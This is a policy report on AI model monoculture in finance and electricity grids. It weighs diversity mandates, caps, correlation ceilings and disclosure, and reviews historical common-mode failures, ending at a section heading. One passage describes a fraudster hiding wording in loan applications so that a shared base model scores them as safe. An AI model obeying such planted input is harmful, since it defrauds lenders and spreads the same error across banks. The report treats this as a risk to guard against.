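# Should Regulators Require Diversity Among the AI Models Used in Critical Sectors?

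## What a model diversity requirement would be and what it is meant to prevent

A model diversity requirement is a rule that would require organisations in a critical sector to use artificial intelligence (AI) models that differ from one another, or reward them for doing so. A critical sector is one whose disruption quickly harms the public, such as banking, payments or electricity. The concern behind such a rule predates current AI. A farmer who plants a single crop can lose all of it to one pathogen, and computer security researchers long ago compared networks of identical machines to such a crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applied the comparison to firms that all screen job or loan applicants with the same algorithm.

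Suppose ten banks buy tools that score loan applications or place trades, each from a different vendor. Their contracts show no common supplier. A supervisor then asks the vendors how they built the tools and learns that seven of the ten started from the same base model, a large general-purpose AI model from which companies make other models and products. Legal writers often call this a "foundation model", as Gaske (2023) does in *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*. Each of the seven vendors trained the base model further on narrower data, such as old loan files or market prices, to produce a model called a fine-tune. The supervisor was asking for the tools' lineage, the record of which base model, which data or which teacher model (a model whose answers are used to train another) each tool came from.

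The ten banks have complete supplier diversity, since they use models from different companies. They may have much less behavioural diversity, the degree to which models give different answers, and especially different errors, on the same inputs. Reading contracts is enough to check supplier diversity, but checking behavioural diversity requires running the models side by side on the same cases. Neither kind guarantees the other. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that one company's recruitment models can differ in whom they reject, while models from separate companies can reject the same people, especially if they share training data, an architecture or a base model.

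*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines monoculture, in the strict sense, as a single algorithm making all the decisions of a certain type. Hardly any sector would meet that definition. A looser sense, in which many institutions decide with the same model or very similar ones, matters more for regulation. The seven banks could be in that position without knowing it. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) uses the term "nth-party" for companies further up a supplier's own supply chain, and says that banks have little ability to monitor the firms in the AI supply chain. Some base models are also open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the learned parameters and anyone can download and fine-tune them. A vendor that does so may have no contract with the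 developer, which leaves no paper trail for a bank to follow.

### Three failures

The same seven tools could fail together in three ways. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, likewise lists dependence on suppliers, cyber risk and market correlations as separate vulnerabilities. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

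The simplest failure is an outage. Say that four of the seven vendors send every query to servers run by the base model's developer, while the other three run downloaded copies on their own machines. If the developer's servers go down, four banks lose their tools and the other three are unaffected. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* gives a comparable example: a long interruption at HireVue, a large vendor of hiring software, could delay recruitment at thousands of employers. A second supplier helps even if its model behaves the same way. An exact copy on other servers might even be preferable, since the bank's decisions would not change when it switched. But the second supplier must not depend on the same part of the system that failed. Two vendors with unrelated models will both go down if they rent computers from the same cloud company and that company has an outage. The bank must also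 be able to move its work to the second supplier in hours rather than months.

A shared vulnerability is harder to escape. A fraudster might find wording that, when hidden in a loan application, makes the base model score the application as safe. If the weakness survives fine-tuning, the same trick works at all seven banks, including the three whose vendors run their own copies. An accidental error, such as misreading a type of document, would spread in the same way. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail at once for one shared reason. Adding a supplier does little by itself. If one of the seven banks picks a second vendor at random from the other nine, it has a six-in-nine chance of getting the same base model again. The bank needs a model on which the attack does not work. A model with a different lineage is more likely to meet that need, but it may not,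 because models with separate origins can still share a weakness.

Models built on the same base model won't necessarily fail together either. The essay *Software Monoculture* observes that computers running the same software still differ a little, which is one reason large internet worms do not infect every machine. Seven fine-tunes with different data, instructions and filters may differ in a similar way, but testing would have to show whether they differ enough to avoid failing together.

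In the remaining case, all seven tools respond alike to bad news about commercial property, without any fault or attack. They mark down the same borrowers, or sell the same assets on the same morning. Economists call it herding when many market participants make the same trade at the same time. Each bank's decision may be defensible on its own, but together the sales push prices down, and the lower prices are more bad news for every tool that takes prices as an input. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) describes the danger as harmonised beliefs and actions, with users exposed to the same blind spots. The worry is systemic risk, the risk that a whole sector stops working rather than one institution in it.

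A second supplier helps against a shared reaction only if its model behaves differently. Even then, a diversity rule could remove only the part of the common response that comes from common error. If the property news really is as bad as the tools indicate, ten loan officers who had never met would also cut their lending. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) bases its argument about investment funds on whether models err independently, in which case one fund's mistakes tend to offset another's, or err together, in which case the funds' trades compound.

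### Why firms end up with the same model

The argument for a rule is that a bank can choose a model that is good for itself and still choose the one that everyone else has. Banks do not want to fail, and they already test the models they buy, but this may not prevent them from all choosing the same one.

Suppose one of the three banks outside the group of seven is replacing its tool, and the most accurate product on the market is another fine-tune of the popular base model. If the bank buys it, it gets better predictions every working day. But in a bad week, eight banks sell instead of seven, and prices fall further than they otherwise would have. The other nine banks, pension funds and borrowers bear most of this cost, though they had no part in the purchase. Economists call a cost that a decision places on outsiders an externality. Each of the seven banks made the same calculation earlier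 and reached the same answer, and none of them caused the resulting risk alone.

Toledo and colleagues say that model diversity works like a public good. All the firms in a market benefit from it whether or not they contribute, so each contributes too little. A regulator who only urges firms to differ will therefore achieve little. They add that convergence also has benefits, since a strong common model can improve pricing in normal times. Ordinary supervision can miss the problem because reviewers examine models one firm at a time. Reviewers at the seven banks could each correctly find that their bank's model was sound, but none would be responsible for noticing that all seven banks used the same one.

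Other pressures push firms toward the same models. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* argues that a few providers are likely to dominate because large AI systems are expensive to design and need scarce staff. Managers also take less career risk with a standard model, because if it fails, it fails for their peers too, and they are less likely to have to explain the choice.

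Competition should encourage traders to differ, since a trader who acts on the same signal as a hundred others earns little from it. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) argues that traders may still converge because the best data sources are available to all large firms, career incentives favour proven methods, and AI lets rivals copy a new idea within days. That argument concerns trading, and the incentive to differ varies by sector. A lender can still profit from good borrowers whom its rivals wrongly turn away, but a grid operator earns nothing by forecasting demand differently from its neighbour.

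Kleinberg and Raghavan show that choices that benefit each firm individually can leave firms worse off collectively, even if no shock ever comes. In their model, two employers hire one person each from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. When both use the algorithm, the second employer gets the algorithm's next choice, with no independent assessment of candidates the algorithm underrated. If the algorithm is just accurate enough that an employer gains slightly by using it even when its rival does, both employers adopt it. But whichever employer hires first is then more likely to take the best person, and it leaves its rival a weaker pool than a human evaluator would have left. As a result,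 both hire worse people on average than if neither had adopted the algorithm.

That loss has a limit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a broader version of the model, self-interested choices achieve at least half the total value of the best coordinated choices. The result holds if each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The bound applies to the quality of the people hired, not to outages, attacks or market crashes.

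### Forms a requirement could take

Proposals differ in whom they would bind, and in whether they look at one firm or at the sector.

| Form | Whom it binds | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A second model inside each firm | Every firm in scope | Firm |
| A cap on one model's share of the sector | Firms that want the popular model, or the company that sells it | Sector |
| A ceiling on measured error correlation | Firms in scope, perhaps only the largest | Sector, through comparisons between firms |
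| A capital charge or a subsidy | Each firm that pays or receives it | Firm, at a rate that depends on the rest of the sector |
| Disclosure of lineage | Vendors and developers, and the firms that buy from them | Firm, with a supervisor combining the records |

The effect of requiring a second model inside each firm depends on how the firm uses it. If the second model is kept on standby, it can take over during an outage. If a bank runs both models on every application and sends disagreements to its staff, a fraudster has to fool both at once. Neither arrangement necessarily diversifies the sector, because if all ten banks install the same two models and combine them in the same way, they will still react alike.

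A cap applies directly to the sector. It is a type of concentration limit, which restricts how much an institution or a sector may depend on one supplier, borrower or product. Hedden and Raghavan, who doubt much of the case against monoculture, quote an earlier proposal to make it illegal for one company, or one company's algorithm, to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. In the example, a 50 per cent cap would require two of the seven banks to change tools. Regulators would have to specify in the rule which two must change, whether to measure the share by banks, loans or money, and whether a fine-tune counts as the base model. If fine-tunes count as separate models, the sector would have ten separate products and already comply with the cap. A cap on the total size of AI-driven trading is a different measure, and Toledo and colleagues warn that it could backfire if the remaining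 firms converge on one platform.

A ceiling on error correlation would directly limit how similarly models behave. Error correlation is how much more often two models fail on the same cases than they would if their failures were independent. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tentatively suggests a closely related limit for systemically important financial institutions: a ceiling of 0.5 on the correlation between the signals that their AI systems produce, where 0 means no common component and 1 means identical signals. The paper would also have regulators require varied training data and issue guidance on varied architectures, which are easier to inspect than behaviour but only indirectly related to it. A bank that complied with a ceiling could later breach it because its competitors had changed their models. Gaske argues that AI regulation can prioritise only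 two of three aims: innovation, control of systemic risk and clear rules. A limit that depends on which models other firms buy gives up some of the clarity.

Charges and subsidies let firms choose their models but change what each choice costs. Regulators already require banks to hold capital, which is funding that can absorb losses, and they could add a surcharge that rises the more a bank's models resemble those of other banks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) sets out a calculation of this kind for fleets of AI agents. The capital needed per agent falls as the fleet grows if the agents are independent, because their losses rarely coincide, but it soon stops falling if they share a base model. Meng and Chen instead propose a trading tax on any two institutions whose orders correlate above a set threshold, in proportion to the excess.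 A subsidy would pay firms to use less common models or developers to maintain them.

A rule that only required firms to disclose lineage would not ban any model. Vendors would report which base model, teacher model and data their products came from, and a supervisor could add up the answers across the sector, as in the example of the ten banks. The other forms of the requirement depend on this kind of information or on direct tests of behaviour, except for the one that has a firm keep a second model of its own. If a supervisor asked every firm to measure itself against one official model, they would all have a reason to resemble it. Toledo and colleagues therefore want disclosure that shows whether firms are converging, without setting a standard model for them to converge on.

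## What regulators have found about shared AI models, and what has been proposed

Supervisors are far from combining lineage records across a sector. Most of what they know comes from questionnaires, mainly about suppliers. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they track AI in finance and received 28 replies from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collect data on AI adoption, usually through surveys. A small majority of those surveys are voluntary, so the firms that answer may not be typical. Fewer than half of the authorities gather data every year and none more often, which is slow for a technology that changes within months. Only a few ask about the risk that AI leads firms to act alike.

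### How much the largest suppliers provide

The fullest public figures come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey a wide range of financial firms. According to the Financial Stability Board's summary, outside companies implemented 33 per cent of the AI uses that firms reported in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Foundation models accounted for 17 per cent of uses. The survey also asked each firm to name its top three providers of cloud services, models and data. Three companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. The three leading model providers made up 44 per cent of the model providers named, up from 18 per cent two years earlier. The 2022 survey came out a month before ChatGPT, so part of that rise probably reflects the arrival of a kind of model that few companies make.

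In 2024, firms rated only about 16 per cent of the AI uses that third parties had implemented, and 12 per cent of foundation-model uses, as highly material. Even so, they ranked dependence on critical third parties second among AI's risks to the financial system, behind cybersecurity.

Adoption has spread since then, but firms still give AI little authority to act on its own. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), gave newer figures in an October speech, *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026). According to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026), she said that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, which produces text, code or images. But only 5 per cent of asset managers in a survey this year gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over trades or investment recommendations. An outage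 at a common supplier could therefore already disrupt a lot of routine work, but a wave of selling with no human involved could happen only if firms delegated more to AI than most now allow. People who follow the same model's advice can still all buy or sell together.

Surveys in Switzerland and Japan found similar dependence. In a 2024 survey by FINMA, the Swiss regulator, more than 90 per cent of responding institutions that used AI used generative chatbots from AI companies. FINMA also found that many smaller institutions rely entirely on outside suppliers for their AI. Many Japanese firms told their regulator in 2024 that they use vendors' AI products, and some said they choose open-source options to depend less on particular providers.

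British evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion but includes no figures. The AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank of England and the FCA run with people from banks, technology companies and universities, has a working group on concentration. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that the group surveyed its members' professional contacts and concluded that concentration arises mainly in models and computing power, where firms have few alternatives. It also concluded that firms rely more on AI delivered as an online service than on models they host themselves. A survey of contacts is weak evidence about a whole sector, and the minutes present these conclusions as members' views rather than official policy. The finding about online services still matters because firms' reliance on them affects how many firms a developer's outage would stop.

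The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November with Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). The paper draws on recent surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. It finds that institutions using the same technology can share a risk even when one uses it to score loans and another to manage a portfolio. It also warns that surveys of AI use differ too much in their definitions, populations and questions to be compared directly. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the same month.

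Much of this concentration comes from the cost of making AI. The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It finds that chips are the most concentrated layer and that a few global companies also control cloud computing. Models tend to be concentrated too, because developers need so much money, computing power and data to enter the market. A bank that wants generative AI often has no alternative to the leading models. Some companies also sell several layers together, at prices that discourage customers from mixing suppliers. A rule requiring diversity among models would leave the chip, cloud computing and training data layers unchanged.

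### What a supplier count leaves out

If the Bank of England asked the ten banks in the previous section to name their model providers, each might name the vendor of its tool, and all ten vendors would be different. The top three providers would then have a 30 per cent share, well below the 44 per cent in the real survey, even though seven of the ten tools come from one base model. The count could also overstate the risk. If all ten banks named the same large developer, they might be using different models for unrelated tasks, with little tendency to fail together.

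Fine-tuning makes the count even less reliable. The Financial Stability Board reports that when firms buy a model and modify it, some describe the result as a third-party model and others as "internally developed". If three more banks each fine-tuned the popular base model and described the result as internally developed, the official figures would show less dependence on outside suppliers, even though more tools shared the same base.

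The Board expects open-weight models to reduce dependence on particular providers, but that would not necessarily make the models in use more diverse. Fifty banks that download the same weights still share any weakness in them, and a regulator who looked only at supplier contracts would miss this.

To measure concentration, the Board proposes that an authority could count how many critical AI services depend on one provider, or on several closely connected ones, and how many systemically important institutions use outside AI for critical operations. For substitutability, meaning how easily a firm could replace a service, it suggests comparing the price and performance of widely used models, which public leaderboards list. This comparison shows whether an alternative exists but gives little indication of how long a bank would need to retest its controls and retrain its staff around a new model.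 The Board found little evidence that authorities examine substitutability in depth.

The Board can offer only indirect indicators of behaviour. It would like authorities to count the institutions that use each popular pre-trained model or training dataset, look for statistical links between AI use and price movements, and ask how much autonomy firms give their models. Direct indicators, such as a measure of how AI models interact, are "not currently available". The Board also says there is still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets.

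It does cite one study that found signs of investors depending on the same AI product. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variance of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This is decent evidence that enough investors used ChatGPT for its absence to show up in market data. It doesn't establish that those investors had been making the same trades, because people who rely on the same assistant for research may reach opposite conclusions.

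According to Bank of England minutes, a second working group of the AI Consortium, on contagion, distinguished outages from correlated errors. An outage at a provider could spread trouble within minutes, and everyone would see it. Correlated errors might build up slowly at many firms and become apparent only when somebody compares the firms. This difference explains why supervisors find outages easier to track. Suppose all seven related tools underestimate the risk of lending to restaurants. Each bank will see a few more bad restaurant loans than it expected and may put them down to chance. Only someone with all seven loan books would notice that the banks had misjudged the same borrowers. The group suggested that supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain what AI systems do, as well as whether each firm can use them safely.

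### What is known about power grids

The electricity sector has no obvious counterpart to the British financial survey. There appear to be no public data on which models grid operators use or how many operators share one, so nobody outside the industry can tell how much it relies on the same few models.

More is known about how grid companies use AI. They apply machine learning mainly to forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and to spotting equipment about to fail. More recently they have begun using generative AI, mostly for paperwork. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a tool from the software company OATI that reads reports of equipment outages. The same year PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, began working with Google on software to help it process applications from new power plants faster. Most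 of these tools are advisory. Forecasts are used in scheduling which plants will run, but conventional software and control-room staff issue the instructions.

A shared model can cause a common failure even if it only gives advice. If three neighbouring grid operators buy forecasts made by the same model, and it underestimates demand on an unusually cold evening, all three will schedule too few power plants. An operator that runs short can normally import power from its neighbours, but that evening the neighbours will be short too. Having a person approve each schedule may not help, because no single schedule will look wrong.

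Grid rules already require some diversity of equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its TOP-001 standard requires transmission operators to have redundant and diversely routed infrastructure for real-time data in their main control centres, and EOP-008 requires backup control functions that do not depend on the main centre. Both standards protect against outages and apply regardless of the software an operator runs. Neither addresses whether the backup centre uses the same forecasting model as the main one, or whether neighbouring operators do.

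The US Department of Energy has so far contributed more analysis than rules. Its *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) groups the risks into four categories: unintended failures of AI, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. A flaw in a widely used base model could fall into the first, second or fourth category, but there is no separate category for how many operators the flaw would affect.

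In the European Union, the AI Act (2024) treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, allow for human oversight and make it robust, and the Act mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. The Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, so an ordinary demand forecast probably falls outside the category. The Act's requirements also apply to each system separately, so every grid operator in Europe could use the same compliant product.

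Another part of the Act does take account of how many organisations use a model. The European Commission can consider a general-purpose model's reach when deciding whether to classify it as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk have extra duties, including testing and incident reporting. Those duties may make a popular model safer, but they don't limit how many banks or grid operators can adopt it.

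The gap in grid data also concerns financial supervisors. The Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the body that watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues. (Meng and Chen's later paper has the same title.) Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the failure of an AI system governing the energy grid could paralyse digital payments and trading platforms and quickly turn into a financial crisis. Using different models at different banks would not remove this risk, because every bank would still need electricity.

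### What officials have proposed

Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey wrote about the danger of uniform AI models in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), shortly before Gensler became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In a July 2023 speech, Gensler warned that firms could herd because they were all getting the same signal from one base model or data supplier. He thought regulators should update their guidance on model risk, but that this would not be enough because the guidance deals mainly with risks at individual firms. The Commission did not adopt a rule on herding during his term. It proposed a rule on predictive technology in 2023, but that rule addressed conflicts of interest between financial firms and their customers, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

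European officials have been similarly cautious about new rules. In May 2024 the ECB examined the dangers of AI in *The rise of artificial intelligence* (ECB, 2024). According to Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*, the bank suggested that more regulation might be needed if market failures emerged that existing prudential rules, which are meant to keep financial institutions sound, could not address.

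A year and a half later, Cecchetti and colleagues ranked eleven features of AI that can worsen systemic risk. They put model uniformity third, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI and the concentration of providers. They argue that similar models can give institutions correlated exposures and amplify market reactions. Their proposals mostly adapt tools that regulators already have. They would recalibrate capital and liquidity requirements, strengthen circuit breakers (rules that halt trading after a sharp price move), label financial products that use AI, and make AI providers and users bear more of the risk they create. They also call for competition and consumer protection policies, complemented by changes to prudential rules. These policies matter for model uniformity because a bank supervisor can raise a bank's capital requirement but has no authority over the market for base models.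 Cecchetti and colleagues note that financial supervisors have no authority over the main AI developers. Their key proposals do not include requiring banks to use different models.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised several more options in *Agents of change* as questions for central banks to consider (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Unlike a diversity rule, such a device doesn't require the authority to know which models anyone uses, because it responds to falling prices whatever the cause. But it acts only after prices have fallen, and only where there is an exchange or something like it to halt. It would not respond if seven banks' tools all stopped approving loans to shops, because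 that would not cause a sudden fall in market prices.

Breeden also asked whether the goals of AI trading agents could include public policy objectives. An agent's goals might, for example, include limiting the damage that its own sales do to a falling market. This could reduce a shared reaction even if every firm used the same model. But it might also give the agents another behavior in common. If they all slowed their sales at the same threshold, traders who learned the threshold would have a reason to sell just before it. The Bank is experimenting with simulations of how agent design affects herding, through a project called Logos.

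To help with recovery from outages and attacks, Breeden asked whether key firms should have "completely separate fail-over capabilities", meaning a second system that takes over if the first stops, or be able to rebuild core systems quickly from bare machines. She also raised arrangements that let one institution take on another's basic functions during a disruption, as a Ukrainian programme called Power Banking has done since 2022. She was speaking about core systems in general rather than AI models, and she did not specify what "separate" means. A fail-over system that runs the same base model in another building would protect against a fire or a power cut but not an attack on the model. One that runs an unrelated model could protect against both, and requiring it would amount to a diversity rule for backups.

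Lagarde's October speech added government orders to the causes of supplier failure. In June 2026, according to The Brussels Times, a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, and Europe abruptly lost both. Access to one, a general-use model, returned weeks later, but only organisations vetted by the US administration could use the other. A bank with contracts with two American developers might have no protection against such an order, since one directive could cover both. It would need a supplier under another government or a model it had already downloaded. Lagarde also repeated the ESRB committee's warning that firms with similar models could react to shocks in the same way and reinforce price moves. She pressed hardest for international cooperation on the most powerful models and, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine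 Lagarde'dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, cited Cold War limits on nuclear weapons as a precedent.

The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing framework. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised that approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, arguing that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened. It called for AI-specific stress tests and asked the government to apply its critical third parties regime to major AI and cloud providers. The committee did not propose a diversity requirement either, but its stress tests could produce some of the evidence that one would need. If a supervisor gave every bank the same scenario and had each run its own models on it, rather than just describe its plans,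 the results would show how far the models moved together.

The FSB's latest proposals concern individual firms. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. According to a summary by Funcas (2026), a Spanish research institute, the consultation contains 12 principles of governance and risk management for financial institutions. The FSB's decisions do not bind its members, so the principles would take effect only where national authorities or firms adopted them. Better governance inside each firm should reduce errors in general, but it cannot by itself make the remaining errors differ from firm to firm. Firms could become more alike if they all respond to the guidance by choosing the most thoroughly tested model.

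The ECB's November 2026 paper follows the same pattern. According to EconoTimes, it recommends fuller data on how firms use AI, closer supervision of the most important providers, and reforms to market safeguards and to supervisors' own abilities. For some failures, supervising providers is an alternative to requiring diversity. If most banks will depend on three developers anyway, supervisors could require those three to keep their servers reliable, fix flaws quickly and warn customers before changing a model. That would make an outage or a shared vulnerability less likely, but it would not reduce the risk that banks all react the same way, because a well-run provider's model can still produce the same sell recommendation for every customer.

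### Scholars' proposals and the missing mandate

The strongest calls for a mandate come from academics, many of whom began with a different concern. The proposal that Hedden and Raghavan quote, to make it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate hiring or lending across a sector, comes from a debate about fairness to applicants. Creel and Hellman made a central argument of that debate in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an employer who rejects a good candidate for an arbitrary reason does not necessarily wrong that person, since the candidate can apply elsewhere. But when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, the same arbitrary reason can shut a person out of a broad range of jobs.

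This argument supports a cap for reasons mostly unrelated to financial crises. It would apply even if the sector were perfectly stable and the algorithm more accurate than the people it replaced. It offers little guidance on power grids, where no applicants are turned away, or on trading. A cap on one company's share would also only partly address the problem, because Creel and Hellman's point about common data implies that two companies could each hold half the market and still reject the same people.

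Jain, Creel and Wilson proposed another remedy in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). They argue that when a model helps to allocate something scarce, such as jobs or loans, the selection should often be partly random instead of always favouring the top scorers. Two banks with identical models could then make different decisions about a borderline applicant, so someone rejected by one would have a chance at the other. This creates some behavioural diversity without a second supplier or model. However, randomizing borderline decisions doesn't correct errors that a model makes with confidence, and few people would want a grid operator to make decisions at random.

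Economists who treat the problem as one of systemic risk have suggested measures closer to financial regulation, such as Meng and Chen's correlation ceiling and trading tax. These measures directly target shared reactions, which the official proposals address least well, but they assume that a regulator can measure how similar the models are.

No financial or energy authority appears to require model diversity yet, whether inside each firm or across a sector. Besides caution, one reason is that the authorities interviewed by the Financial Stability Board prefer rules that apply to any technology, and plan to rely on existing frameworks unless AI-specific ones become necessary. The Board also warns that using too many providers can make a firm's systems too complex to manage easily, which counts against any rule that only adds suppliers. Authorities also lack the figures they would need to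 enforce a ceiling on correlation. The most practical first step may be to count how many institutions use each of the popular pre-trained models, which is one of the Board's own proxies. An authority could add this question to a survey it already runs, but it would need to ask vendors as well as banks, because the seven banks in the earlier example would not know the answer.

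## Past failures of systems that all behaved alike

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a shared AI model causing a sector-wide failure. The closest evidence is the study that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in share trading, but markets kept working through those outages. The debate over a diversity rule must therefore draw on older technology. Four cases are useful because investigators worked out what the systems had in common and why they acted together.

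| Case | What the systems had in common | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| German solar inverters before 2012 | A cut-off frequency set by a technical rule | Shared reaction, found before it happened |
| Blue Cut fire, California, 2016 | Hasty frequency readings and narrow voltage limits | Partly shared vulnerability, partly shared reaction |
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Similar portfolios | Shared reaction |
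| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | The same security software | Shared vulnerability |

### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

Continental Europe's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Until April 2011, German rules required every generator on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar panels, to disconnect if the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. VDE/FNN's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release from the body that writes the connection rules, says the requirement dated from a time when small generators hardly mattered.

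Solar panels were made to disconnect at unusual frequencies for a sound safety reason, since they can keep a street's wires live after a fault separates it from the main grid, endangering anyone working on them. An unusual frequency is one sign of such a separation. But ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by Europe's association of transmission operators, warns that a single disconnection threshold can endanger the whole grid when a large number of generators use it.

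Suppose a cable exporting power from Germany fails on a sunny afternoon. The sudden surplus pushes the grid's frequency up to 50.2 hertz, and every older solar system switches off at the same moment. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* put the loss at about 9 gigawatts (GW), the output of nine to 13 large power plants. The reserve for the entire European grid could cover 3 GW. A modest surplus would become a large shortage, and the frequency would plunge. At 49.5 hertz, another 27 GW of German wind, biomass and other plants were also set to switch off automatically. At about 49 hertz, protective equipment starts to disconnect customers.

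None of this happened. According to VDE/FNN, the frequency had never reached 50.2 hertz in normal operation, and experts thought it unlikely to. Engineers could only calculate the size of the loss, but they could do so with some confidence because they knew the settings. ENTSO-E simulated the sequence with low demand, a starting frequency of 50.1 hertz and a sudden 2 GW drop in consumption. Even with the German and Italian repair programmes complete, 6.3 GW of generation disconnected at 50.2 hertz in the simulation, another 6 GW dropped out as the frequency fell, and customers began to lose power. In a second run, which limited the generation that would disconnect at 50.2 hertz to 4.5 GW, the frequency stayed above 49.7 hertz and nobody lost power.

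ENTSO-E recommended that 4.5 GW limit for the whole grid and divided it among countries, with about 3.2 GW for Germany and 0.5 GW for France. The limit applies to concentration of behaviour, because it counts generators by what they do at 50.2 hertz, regardless of who made them. To set it, ENTSO-E needed to know how much generation shared the cut-off and how large a sudden loss the grid could absorb. Financial supervisors don't have the equivalent of either number for AI models. ENTSO-E declined to weigh the limit against its cost, comparing it to fire stairs, which a building must have however unlikely a fire is.

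Germany responded in July 2012 with an ordinance, Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), which required network companies to adjust most existing solar systems above 10 kilowatts. If an inverter could reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose, technicians had to set it to do so. If it could only switch off, they had to give it one of 16 cut-offs between 50.25 and 51.00 hertz, so that the cut-offs were spread evenly over the affected capacity in each control zone. Owners did not have to replace inverters that could do neither. FNN had expected scattered cut-offs to make up about two-thirds of the work, according to the slides in its *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011).

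This is a rare example of a government requiring machines to behave differently from one another. It preferred inverters that reduce output gradually, and variety was a substitute for equipment that could not do so. Gradual inverters all follow the same curve, which is safe because the curve is gentle. Breeden's idea of giving trading agents public policy objectives rests on similar reasoning, that a common response does less harm if it is mild. Buying inverters from different companies would not have helped, because the rule that made them behave alike applied to every manufacturer.

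The adjustment was cheap per device but slow. VDE/FNN estimated in 2011 that technicians would have to visit or update about 315,000 systems, costing €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 each, excluding administrative costs at manufacturers and network companies. By August 2014 they had adjusted about 200,000, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), which attributed delays to the number of parties involved. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018) reported that the programme eventually covered about 500,000 solar systems, so the early estimate may be too low. Electricity customers bore much of the cost. The ordinance let network companies recover half of it through grid fees, and a 2012 bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 17/8877*,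 provided for the other half to come from the surcharge that funded renewable energy.

Six years after the ordinance, Döring and colleagues described the 50.2 hertz work as finished, but they could not tell whether Germany had met its limit of 3.16 GW on the capacity that could disconnect at once. The figure could be anywhere from 2.65 to 3.35 GW because nobody had reliable information about the settings of some inverters. They also found the effect of the scattered cut-offs unclear, since the rules did not specify how quickly an inverter had to switch off. A regulator that required variety among AI models would have the same trouble checking compliance, and variety among models is far harder to describe than a cut-off frequency.

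### The Blue Cut fire

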